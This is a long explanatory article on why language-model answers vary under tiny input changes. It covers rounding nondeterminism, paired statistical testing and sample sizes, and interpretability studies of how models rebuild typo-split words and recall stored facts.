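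At temperature 0, the software takes the most probable token, but the output still varies in practice because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, since rounding loses the 0.1, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traced the variation mainly to the way servers group many users' requests into batches. The size of a batch affects the order of the additions, so other people's traffic can shift the probabilities slightly.

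The laboratory sent Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 responses were identical. The fix slowed a test workload on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42.

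The number and type of chips a model runs on can also change its output, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports. The problem is worse for reasoning models, where a tiny difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

Rounding rarely matters when the model strongly prefers one token. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), hardware and batch size had a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. *M-GATE* (2026) similarly attributes the variation that remains at temperature 0 to the few items on which two options are nearly tied.

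Long tasks contain many such near-ties. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two runs of the same coding model at temperature 0 on 980 web-development tasks. The set-ups differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have matched, but 113 of the 980 results (11.5 percent) flipped between pass and fail. For a second model, 104 of 820 flipped.

### How a single run misleads

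If a model answers a question correctly in 80 percent of runs, the chance that one run is right and the next is wrong is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the chance of the reverse is the same. Two runs therefore disagree 32 percent of the time. For a question the model gets right in 95 percent of runs, they disagree 9.5 percent of the time.

If a model always answers 700 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly, always fails 100, and gets each of the other 200 right in 80 percent of runs, its average accuracy is 86 percent. A tester runs the questions once, then runs them again with typos that have no effect on the model. On average, 64 answers will flip between right and wrong, 32 in each direction. Accuracy will hardly change, but the tester will have about 32 questions that the model seems to fail because of a typo.

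Keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly the first time, as Yu and colleagues did with paraphrases, makes this worse because it excludes the 32 lucky corrections but still counts the 32 new errors.

Testers can separate the effect of rewording from chance by repeating each version. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) did this in *JudgeSense* with 25 judge models on 880 items. Each judge model received every item twice with one wording of the instructions and twice with another. The effect of rewording is the agreement between the two wordings minus the agreement between two runs of the same wording. These are the results for two judge models that rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

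| Judge model | Same rating after rewording | Same rating on identical input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.8% | 100.0% | −33.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.6% | 67.0% | −5.4 points |

Without the repeats, DeepSeek would look slightly more sensitive to wording than Llama. The repeats show that rewording accounts for all of Llama's disagreement but little of DeepSeek's, and the uncertainty interval for DeepSeek includes zero.

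Subtraction can miss a real effect when a model often contradicts itself on identical input, because little agreement is left for rewording to reduce. A wrong setting caused this in a pilot run. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion when agreement on identical input is below 90 percent, which rules out the DeepSeek figure above. Across the judge models that met this threshold, rewording lowered agreement by 3.4 to 18.1 points more than repetition did, depending on the task.

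### The paired test

McNemar's test shows whether a net loss is larger than chance would plausibly produce. It needs two counts: *b*, the questions the edit broke (right when clean, wrong when perturbed), and *c*, the questions it repaired. Questions with the same result both times reveal nothing about which version is harder, so the test ignores them. If the edit makes no difference on average, each changed result is as likely to be a break as a repair, like the toss of a coin. The simplest form of the test is

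χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*).

A larger χ² means a smaller p-value, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the edit had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The table compares two results on 1,000 questions.

| | 60 broken, 40 repaired | 30 broken, 10 repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | 2 points | 2 points |
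| Equivalent in coin tosses | 60 heads in 100 | 30 heads in 40 |
| χ² | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| p-value from χ² | 0.046 | 0.002 |
| Exact p-value | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| 95% interval for the loss | 0.0 to 4.0 points | 0.8 to 3.2 points |

Whether the 60–40 split counts as significant depends on the version of the test. The exact version calculates the coin-toss probability directly. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common approximation, which subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring. This gives a χ² of 3.61 and the same p-value as the exact version, 0.057. The 30–10 split is strong evidence under every version.

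The exact version is safer when few answers change. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes 8 of 20 items and breaks 1. The test uses only these nine items, and the exact p-value is 0.039.

Large benchmarks can produce borderline results too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares Gemma-7B with Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a short text. The models' scores differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 from the χ² test and 0.054 from the exact test. More data is needed when a p-value is this close to 0.05, whether it falls above or below.

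Testers lose a lot of information if they compare only the two accuracies, as if the clean and perturbed questions were unrelated. For scores of 80 and 78 percent on 1,000 questions, this unpaired comparison gives a p-value of about 0.27 for both columns of the table. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired one.

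Running many tests also produces false alarms. If a tester tries fifteen harmless edits at a threshold of 0.05 and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 54 percent. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here means requiring a p-value below about 0.003.

### How many questions

The number of questions a study needs depends on how many answers change. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the reasoning behind a formula that also works for perturbations:

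smallest detectable loss ≈ 2.8 × √(*d* ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of questions and *d* is the share whose result flips. "Detectable" means that the study has an 80 percent chance of finding a significant result if the true loss is that large. With 1,000 questions and 10 percent of results flipping, the smallest detectable loss is 2.8 points, so the study would miss a true loss of 2 points about half the time. The table gives the approximate number of questions needed.

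| Share of results that flip | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3,100 | 800 | 350 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 870 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,700 |
| 32% | 25,100 | 6,300 | 2,800 |

Repeated runs reduce the random variation within each question. They can't make up for a small sample of questions, because the edit may really help on some questions and hurt on others. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends a pilot of two or three runs and, usually, spending the rest of the budget on more questions. Its own experiment, with 99 coding problems, could not detect prompt effects smaller than about 5 points.

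If the benchmark is fixed, extra runs may be the only way to detect a small gain. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents on 500 tasks, in which detecting a 2-point gain took about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

A result that isn't significant does not show that a model is robust, because the study may have been too small to detect a loss. To show robustness, the tester chooses the largest loss that would not matter, such as 2 points, and checks that the whole 90 percent interval for the change lies between −2 and +2. If 10 percent of results flip and the true loss is zero, this takes about 2,100 questions for an 80 percent chance of success. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that requires only about 1,500, because it accounts for the chance that the interval crosses one limit but not the other.

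### Made-up words before the question

McNemar's test detects only a net change, so it finds no effect when as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The two nearly balanced on each model Tran tested, where about fifty answers changed. Repeated runs can show whether such changes are more than noise.

In July 2026, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang published the most thorough study of this kind, *The Illusion of Robustness*. They placed irrelevant text before questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult academic questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others.

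The irrelevant text was 10,000 tokens of random strings, each three to eight letters long, with real English words removed. The question stayed the same. Eight models answered each question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, with each of ten different texts used twice. The models ran at temperature 1, either without reasoning first or at their lowest reasoning setting.

For each question, the change Δ is the share of correct answers with the text minus the share without it. Zhang and colleagues define two measures:

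- **Instability** is the average size of Δ over all questions, ignoring whether it is positive or negative.
- **Worst-tail degradation** is the average loss among the 10 percent of questions that lost most.

Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect. If a model has an 80 percent chance of answering a question correctly, its scores on two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 10 percentage points on average by chance alone. Choosing the worst tenth of questions increases the error, because it favors questions that scored badly by chance.

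Zhang and colleagues estimated the noise floor by resampling. For each question, a program took the 20 answers without the text and drew new sets from them at random. It labelled one set "without text" and the others "with text", then calculated both measures. The researchers averaged each measure over 1,000 repetitions to estimate how large it would be if the text had no effect, then subtracted that average from the results. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, instability was 9.5 percent before the correction and 4.9 percent after it. Worst-tail degradation fell from 28.9 to 12.2, so noise accounted for more than half of the raw figure.

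The table gives corrected results for five models on GPQA, in percentage points except for clean accuracy, which is in percent.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
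| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on each of the four benchmarks, but its worst-affected questions lost 4 to 12 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability, 13.6 percent, and its average accuracy rose by 8.5 points, so its changes did not cancel out. Mistral had the largest worst-tail figure, 53.2 percent, but it comes from only 19 questions.

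Subtracting the noise floor tends to understate instability rather than exaggerate it, because luck and a real effect sometimes partly cancel. For the worst tail, Zhang and colleagues also chose the questions using half of the runs and measured the loss on the other half. This removes the bias from picking questions that did badly by chance, and the losses were generally similar or slightly larger (61.7 points for Mistral on GPQA).

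The affected questions differed by model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00, and the tenth of questions that lost most in one model barely overlapped with the tenth that lost most in another. Noise can't explain this, since the changes in two halves of the same model's runs correlated at 0.73 on average. A tester therefore can't find a model's vulnerable questions by testing a different model.

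Three other models judged whether each question was ambiguous, but their judgments did not predict where the model's accuracy changed. The model's own uncertainty was a modest predictor. Accuracy tended to change more, though in either direction, on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without the text.

Even ten tokens of made-up words had a measurable effect, and longer texts usually had a larger one. Web pages, random tokens and earlier quiz questions also made answers unstable. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 percent and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. A low reasoning setting also sharply reduced both in GPT-5.4, but higher settings did not remove the worst losses. Few users paste thousands of nonsense words before a question, so these figures better indicate how much answers can change than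 what errors users will see.

### Requiring sixteen correct answers

A score that requires success on every try, such as the share of questions answered correctly in every version, falls as tries are added. A model with a 98 percent chance of success on each try will succeed on all of 16 independent tries only 72 percent of the time (0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72).

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers released in November, uses a measure of this kind. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants with changes such as new names, reordered clauses or a different picture layout.

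Under the strict measure, a model passes a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly in four out of four runs. The researchers ran each question six times and calculated the chance that four runs drawn from those six would all be correct. This chance is 1 for six correct runs, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. The family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions, so a single wrong answer in 24 runs reduces the score from 1 to 1/3.

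The table compares the measured scores with the scores that 16 independent tries would give. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct if tries were independent | All 16 correct, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 70 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 65 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 59 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 59 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 49 | 80.5 |
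| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 23 | 63.0 |

The top five models scored 96 to 98 percent on one try and averaged 85.8 percent under the strict measure. That average is well above what independent tries would give, because the failures cluster. A model that always fails the same few questions loses only the families that contain them, while the same number of errors spread at random would affect many more families. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall, averaged over the 18 models, to questions that a model failed in all six runs and half to questions with mixed results, which are the only part due to run-to-run variation.

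Failing one question in a family was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. Among the top 12 models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one question. This suggests sensitivity to small changes, but one variant may also be harder than the rest. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while models made few errors on the other three questions.

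The benchmark also differs from a test of meaning-preserving changes. The researchers kept a variant only if at least one model in a panel of seven failed it, so the questions over-represent the models' weaknesses. Some variants change the correct answer. Images accompany 58.1 percent of the questions, and an AI judge that reviewed the errors attributed 73 percent of the wrong answers to misreading a picture. For the nine best models, the strict score was 83 to 97 percent on text-only families and 64 to 89 percent on those with images.

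Refusals also count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. The strict measure has no human score for comparison, because the volunteers answered only the original questions, once each. They answered 90.8 percent correctly.

### A control for the edit itself

Repeats can show that an edit changed the answers, but not which feature of the edit was responsible. When a tester replaces "he" with "she" in a patient's history, both the patient's gender and the text change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer on 14.9 percent of 919 medical questions. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed the answer on 14.1 percent. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the experiment gives no reason to think the model is especially sensitive to gender.

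Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient cases by Gourabathina and colleagues, with two Llama models. MedPerturb uses the same kinds of edit (gender, hedging and dramatic language) as Gourabathina and colleagues' study of treatment advice. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers changed more than they did on repeated runs of identical input. In 12 of those 14, they changed no more than they did after a paraphrase. Subtracting a noise floor, as Gourabathina and colleagues did in the treatment study, is therefore not enough to attribute a change to one feature of the message.

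The control edit has to be about as large as the edit under test. When paraphrases changed 60 percent of the tokens instead of 5 percent, the share of answers that changed on whether to manage the problem at home rose from 6 to 14 percent. A control that is too small would make the tested edit look more harmful than it is, and one that is too large would hide a real effect. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning also makes a real effect harder to detect, because it raises the rate of changed answers that the tested edit has to exceed. With only 100 cases, the reanalysis could have missed modest effects.

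### A minimum design

The following design suits a question such as "Do typos in 5 percent of words lower this model's accuracy?"

1. Before running anything, choose the edit, its severity and the smallest loss that would matter. Estimate the share of results that flip from a pilot of about 200 questions, and read the number of questions from the table above. Without a pilot, 2,000 questions is a reasonable target for a loss of 2 points.

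2. Run the clean and perturbed versions at least twice each, and preferably three times, even at temperature 0. Use the same model version and settings, and mix the requests together so that changes on the server affect both versions equally. Two thousand questions, two versions and three runs make 12,000 requests. Claims about individual questions need far more repeats, around 20 per version.

3. Compare two clean runs to get the noise floor. To claim that one feature of an edit matters, such as a patient's gender, add a third version with a neutral edit of the same size.

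4. Analyse by question. Average each question's runs within each version and subtract one average from the other. To get an interval for the mean loss, draw questions at random from the list, with repetition, until the new list is as long as the original. Recalculate the loss, repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95 percent of the results. Keep all versions of a question together, and never count three runs of 1,000 questions as 3,000 questions.

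5. Be careful with claims about models in general. Seven of the 25 judge models in *JudgeSense* came from one company, and related models tend to share weaknesses. When Bellibatlu and colleagues treated all 25 as independent, the effect of rewording exceeded their threshold on all four tasks. When they grouped the models by company, it did so on only two.

A report of the test should give clean and perturbed accuracy, the numbers of broken and repaired questions, the noise floor, the interval for the loss in accuracy, and the numbers of questions, runs and edits tried. It should also state the model version, temperature and reasoning setting. For the 60–40 example, the main result could be written as: "Accuracy fell from 80.0 to 78.0 percent on 1,000 questions (95 percent interval for the loss: 0.0 to 4.0 points), with 60 questions broken and 40 repaired. Two runs of the clean questions differed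 on 70 questions."

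## Why the answer changes when the meaning does not

A controlled test can show that an edit changed a model's answers, but to find out why, researchers have to examine the model's internal calculations. They can do this only when the developer has published the model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

### What a typo does to the input

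A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, and breaks any word that is not on the list into pieces that are. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give an example from a task in which the model must give the word for "a young swan" (cygnet). "Young" is a single token, but if a stray letter turns it into "youneg", which is not on the list, the tokeniser produces "you" and "neg".

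A reader sees almost the same word, but the model receives two tokens that normally have nothing to do with youth. Many tokenisers store the space before a word as part of its first token, so the lack of a space in "neg" is the main sign that the two tokens belong together.

The model converts each token into a list of numbers, several thousand long in a mid-sized model, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention sublayer moves information between positions, so the list for "neg" can be affected by "you". A feed-forward sublayer then processes each position separately. Both sublayers add their results to the list, which researchers call the hidden state of that position. After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position.

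### Rebuilding the word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, showed that a model's early and middle layers put word fragments back together. They used the logit lens, which takes a hidden state partway through the model and finds the token in the model's vocabulary that it most resembles. Researchers usually use this technique to see which word the model is about to predict next, but Kaplan and colleagues adapted it to see which word the hidden state represented at the current position.

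One study split words that are normally a single token, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", without changing any letters. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the hidden state at the last piece most resembled the original word in more than 80 percent of cases at the best layer, around layer 15. For words with a typo, the figure was about 40 percent. If a word counts as recovered when it appears at any layer, the figures were 93 percent for split words and 66 percent for words with typos. The model therefore recovers most split words, but wrong letters make recovery much harder.

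A model may still have the meaning of a word that the logit lens can't find. Typos lower accuracy far less than you would expect from these recovery rates, probably because the rest of the sentence often supplies the information the damaged word would have added.

The logit lens shows that a word is present in the hidden state, but not which part of the model put it there. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) uses activation patching to find this out. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some of the internal numbers from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the output then looks like that of the first run, the copied numbers carried the information that made the two outputs differ.

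Busigin and Pinter chose pairs of split words that share their second piece. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" works well, meaning the model ends up with nearly the same hidden state as when "poor" is a single token. Splitting "error" into "err" and "or" works badly. For each pair, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one early attention sublayer from the run on the word that split well into the run on the word that split badly. Over thousands of pairs, this moved the result an average of 53 percent of the way towards the word that split well. The second piece is the same in both words, so the attention output must carry information about the first piece.

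In the other kind of pair, the first piece is the same, as in "fo" and "lder" against "fo" and "od". Here, copying the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, while copying the output of the feed-forward sublayer in the same layer closed 53 percent. The attention sublayer passes the first piece along, and the feed-forward sublayer combines it with the second. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in all twelve models they tested. Most of this process took one to five layers in models whose attention uses the distance between tokens, and five to ten in models that number positions from the start of the text.

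The effect of splitting a word depends on where the split falls. Llama 2 7B treats "ad" and "vanced" almost exactly like "advanced", and predicts continuations such as "technology". When the split is "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft", as if the "d" had started the word "draft". Two typos in the same word can therefore have very different effects, depending on how they split it.

The two studies disagree about the second step. Kaplan and colleagues believe the feed-forward sublayers look the word up in a kind of internal dictionary. Busigin and Pinter gradually turned the feed-forward output up from zero to normal strength, and the quality of the rebuilt word rose smoothly. They take this as evidence against a look-up. The difference matters for typos, because a look-up might find nothing for a misspelled word, while a smooth combination could produce something close to the right one.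 Neither study settles this, and Busigin and Pinter tested only correctly spelled words that are normally a single token.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need to rebuild words from their letters to answer questions. They fed three models questions one letter at a time, with no boundaries between words. These are the results on ARC-Challenge.

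| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss when split into letters | Words recovered at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.6 | 4.0 points | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 4.0 points | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.6 | 33.8 points | 71% |

The researchers then subtracted the part of each hidden state pointing towards the rebuilt word. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in the early layers but hardly at all when they started in the late ones, so the models used the rebuilt words early on. Blocking attention between a word's letters in the early layers also lowered both recovery and accuracy.

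However, the share of words a model recovers doesn't predict how many points it loses. Llama recovered more words than Qwen but lost eight times as many points. The study found that Llama recovers only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest later, which may be too late to help.

Rebuilding a word from its pieces may also explain why errors do more harm when they are concentrated in a few words, as Hu and colleagues found in simulated typing. One wrong letter usually leaves a piece that still resembles part of the word, but three may leave none. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by looking inside a model.

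### Neurons that respond to typos

A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward sublayer, and a model has hundreds of thousands or more. Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons that respond specifically to typos. They compared each neuron's activity on questions with a typo, on the clean questions, and on clean questions with words split into as many tokens as the typo produced. They included the last group to avoid mistaking neurons that respond to any split word for neurons that respond to typos. They labelled the 0.5 percent of neurons with the largest extra response "typo neurons".

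They then set the output of these neurons to zero and, as a control, did the same to an equal number of random neurons. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the three Gemma 2 models at naming a word from its definition.

| Model | Text | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Clean | 100 | 98 | 84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Typo | 86 | 87 | 73 |
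| Gemma 2 9B | Clean | 100 | 99 | 93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Typo | 93 | 96 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Clean | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Typo | 95 | 94 | 91 |

Accuracy on the questions without typos is 100 percent because Tsuji and colleagues kept only questions that each model had answered correctly. They also put the typo in the most important word of the definition, so the drop in accuracy does not measure the effect of an average typo.

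Switching off its typo neurons lowered Gemma 2 2B's score from 86 to 73 percent on questions with a typo and from 100 to 84 percent on clean questions. Both scores were 14 points lower than when random neurons were switched off. Against the same baseline, the 9B model lost 6 points on both kinds of question, and the 27B model lost 2 points on clean questions and 3 on those with typos. These neurons therefore matter for handling words in general, but the experiment gives no sign that they matter more for misspelled ones. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the neurons also process general features of grammar and word structure.

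The name "typo neuron" is also ambiguous because, as Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge, their method can't distinguish a neuron that repairs a typo from one that the typo disrupts. Gemma 2 had many typo neurons in its early layers, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had many in their late layers, and all had some in the middle, where models draw on the wider context. When Gemma 2 answered correctly despite the typo, more of the active typo neurons were in the early part of the middle layers. This suggests that context helps with the repair, but the evidence is only correlational.

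Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer, gave weaker results. In Gemma 2 27B, switching off the heads that responded most to typos cut accuracy on inputs with typos to 67 percent, but switching off random heads cut it to 33 percent.

### How a small difference grows or fades

A typo first changes one or two tokens, and the model's many layers can then correct the difference or pass it on. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, traced this in five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They damaged questions by shuffling the letters inside words or replacing words, then copied hidden states from the run on the original question into the run on the damaged one, one position at a time.

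In the early layers, copying had the largest effect at the damaged words. In later layers it had more effect at the undamaged words, and in the last layers nearly all the effect was at the last position, where the model produces its answer. By the middle of the model, the influence of a damaged word has moved to other positions, so restoring the word itself no longer helps much.

Garg and Beck also trained small models only on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. One of these models still continued about half of the sequences correctly when 40 percent of the numbers were damaged. A model can therefore tolerate some damage without being trained on damaged input, at least when the rest of the input repeats the same information.

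To find out what distinguished the failures, researchers moved the clean hidden state towards the damaged one in steps. A quarter of the way, the model's output had changed roughly in proportion to the movement, whether or not the model had answered the damaged question correctly. At the full distance, the change in output departed from proportionality about eight times as much in the failed cases as in the others. This would explain why models often tolerate light noise but lose accuracy quickly as the noise increases. Part of the gap comes from how the cases were sorted, though, because a case counts as failed only if the damage changed the output a lot.

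Chan and colleagues tested how different changes to the input text affect GPT-2. At each layer, they measured how similar the hidden states were for clean and altered text. The states were least similar when the altered text had random characters or keyboard typos, and much more similar when some of its tokens were shuffled. At a perturbation rate of 5 percent, typos changed about half of the text that GPT-2 wrote afterwards and synonyms changed 13 percent, on a scale where 100 percent means completely different.

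Two details make typos look worse in these comparisons. Typo rates are per letter and synonym rates are per word, so typos in 5 percent of letters damage more than a fifth of all five-letter words. Typos also change the number of tokens, so tokens at the same position in the clean and altered texts may belong to different words. Chan and colleagues warn about this misalignment and used activation patching only for edits that keep the number of tokens the same.

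Replacing 30 percent of tokens and replacing 30 percent of words changed GPT-2's output by almost the same amount (58 and 57 percent), but the text with replaced tokens was much harder for the model to predict. Two edits can therefore have similar effects on the output for different reasons.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, traced the effects of edits to GSM8K word problems through three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They changed the characters' names or wrote numbers differently, for example "5 dollars" for "$5". At each layer, they used the logit lens to read the next-token prediction for both versions and measured how far the predictions differed.

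In Mistral-7B, the difference between the two versions at layer 4 was already 1.7 times as large for problems that went from right to wrong as for the others. At the last layer it was 9.9 times as large, as expected, since the final predictions must differ if the answers do. The two versions' top predictions also diverged earlier for the failed problems, by about two layers on average in each model.

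To measure growth, Han and colleagues calculated the share of the remaining layers at which the difference was larger than at the layer before. For Mistral-7B, this share was 62 percent for failed problems and 55 percent for stable ones, and the gaps were smaller for the other two models. The measure is therefore a weak predictor. Given one failed and one stable problem, it would identify the failed one at most 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

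Activation patching, which here meant copying hidden states from the original problem, restored the right answer in 43 of 60 failures for Llama-3-8B, 3 of 60 for Mistral-7B and none of 60 for Qwen2.5-7B. Han and colleagues conclude that Llama's failures are concentrated in a few layers and that the other models' failures are spread through the model. The edits may also have interfered with the method. The unit comes before the number in "$5" and after it in "5 dollars", so copying by position could put the state for the unit in the place of the number.

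The failures are suspiciously common. This table shows the share of problems that each model solved in the original version but not in the altered one.

| Model | Both edits | New names | Numbers written differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These are shares of all the problems, not just of those the models had solved. Mistral's 63.1 percent means that it solved at least 63 percent of the original problems and at most 37 percent after changes such as "$5" to "5 dollars". Most studies find far smaller effects. In *GSM-Symbolic*, changing only the names hardly affected most models. The rates in *Fragile Reasoning* leave out problems that went from wrong to right, which makes them higher than the accuracy drop, but this can't explain most of the gap. Another possible explanation is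 that a program misread some of the models' answers. If so, tracing those failures through the layers would reveal little about why models misunderstand altered questions.

Han and colleagues had little success repairing these failures. They added the average difference between original and altered hidden states back into the model, or retrained a few layers. At best, this fixed 27 of Llama's 222 failures (12 percent), and 5 and 7 percent of the failures in the other two models. Some of these fixes may be luck, because failures are concentrated among questions where the model was already nearly tied between answers, and almost any small change to the model will reverse a few of them.

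### Dependence on familiar wording

Rewording a sentence doesn't damage any words, so a failure to rebuild damaged words can't explain its effects. The model may instead have learned a fact from particular kinds of sentence and handle it less well in others. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten models in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by measuring how well the models' hidden states separate true statements from false ones.

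Researchers trained a small program, called a probe, to tell from a language model's hidden state at the end of a statement whether the statement was true. The probe was almost always right on simple statements. They then altered the statements with typos, extra punctuation, translation into French or Spanish, and inverted word order like Yoda's in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). Each probe was also trained on altered statements, so a lower score means that the hidden states of true and false statements had become harder to separate, not that the alterations were new to the probe.

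To measure how unfamiliar a statement was, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which is low when the model finds each token easy to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. For one family of models whose training text is public, statements with a low perplexity also contained word sequences that were common in that text, so the measure is a reasonable stand-in for familiarity.

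As perplexity rose, true and false statements became harder to tell apart on all four datasets, at similar rates for most models. The decline was just as steep for questions the model had answered correctly in their normal form. Haller and colleagues conclude that what models know is tied to how their training text expressed it.

This evidence is correlational. A typo makes a sentence less familiar but also damages its words, and the slope can't show which of the two lowered the score. The inverted sentences followed the same pattern with their words intact, so they are better evidence.

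Unfamiliar wording does not explain two other results. Translation made true and false statements much harder to separate but hardly raised their perplexity. Some subjects with less familiar wording, such as electrical engineering, also held up better under the edits than subjects with familiar wording, such as American history. Having seen more text on a subject did not reliably make a model's knowledge of it more robust. The largest Llama model had the steepest decline with the probe, but larger models did slightly better when asked directly whether a statement was true.

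A memorised test question is the extreme case of familiar wording, because the model may depend on that exact text.

### Facts that a model holds but doesn't produce

A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a Google Research study, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to continue, or to answer a question about what came next. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article: two wordings of a question about the item that comes later in the text, and two of a question about the item that comes first. The model had to answer all four correctly more than half of the time.

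Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34 percent of them. When they reasoned before answering, that share fell to 11 or 12 percent. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited pages, but it could recall only 63 percent of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 85 percent from the most visited.

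Calderon and colleagues changed the direction of the question. "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" asks for the Boardwalk club, and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" asks for Oasis. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the stored facts in the first direction and 74 percent in the reverse one. With answer options to choose from, models did as well or better in the reverse direction, which suggests that they store the link between the two names but have trouble recalling it in reverse. Darth Sahara (2026), in *В Google выяснили, почему умные нейросети «тупят» на простых вопросах*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, attributed the errors to word order, but the two questions have different answers, so neither is a rewording of the other.

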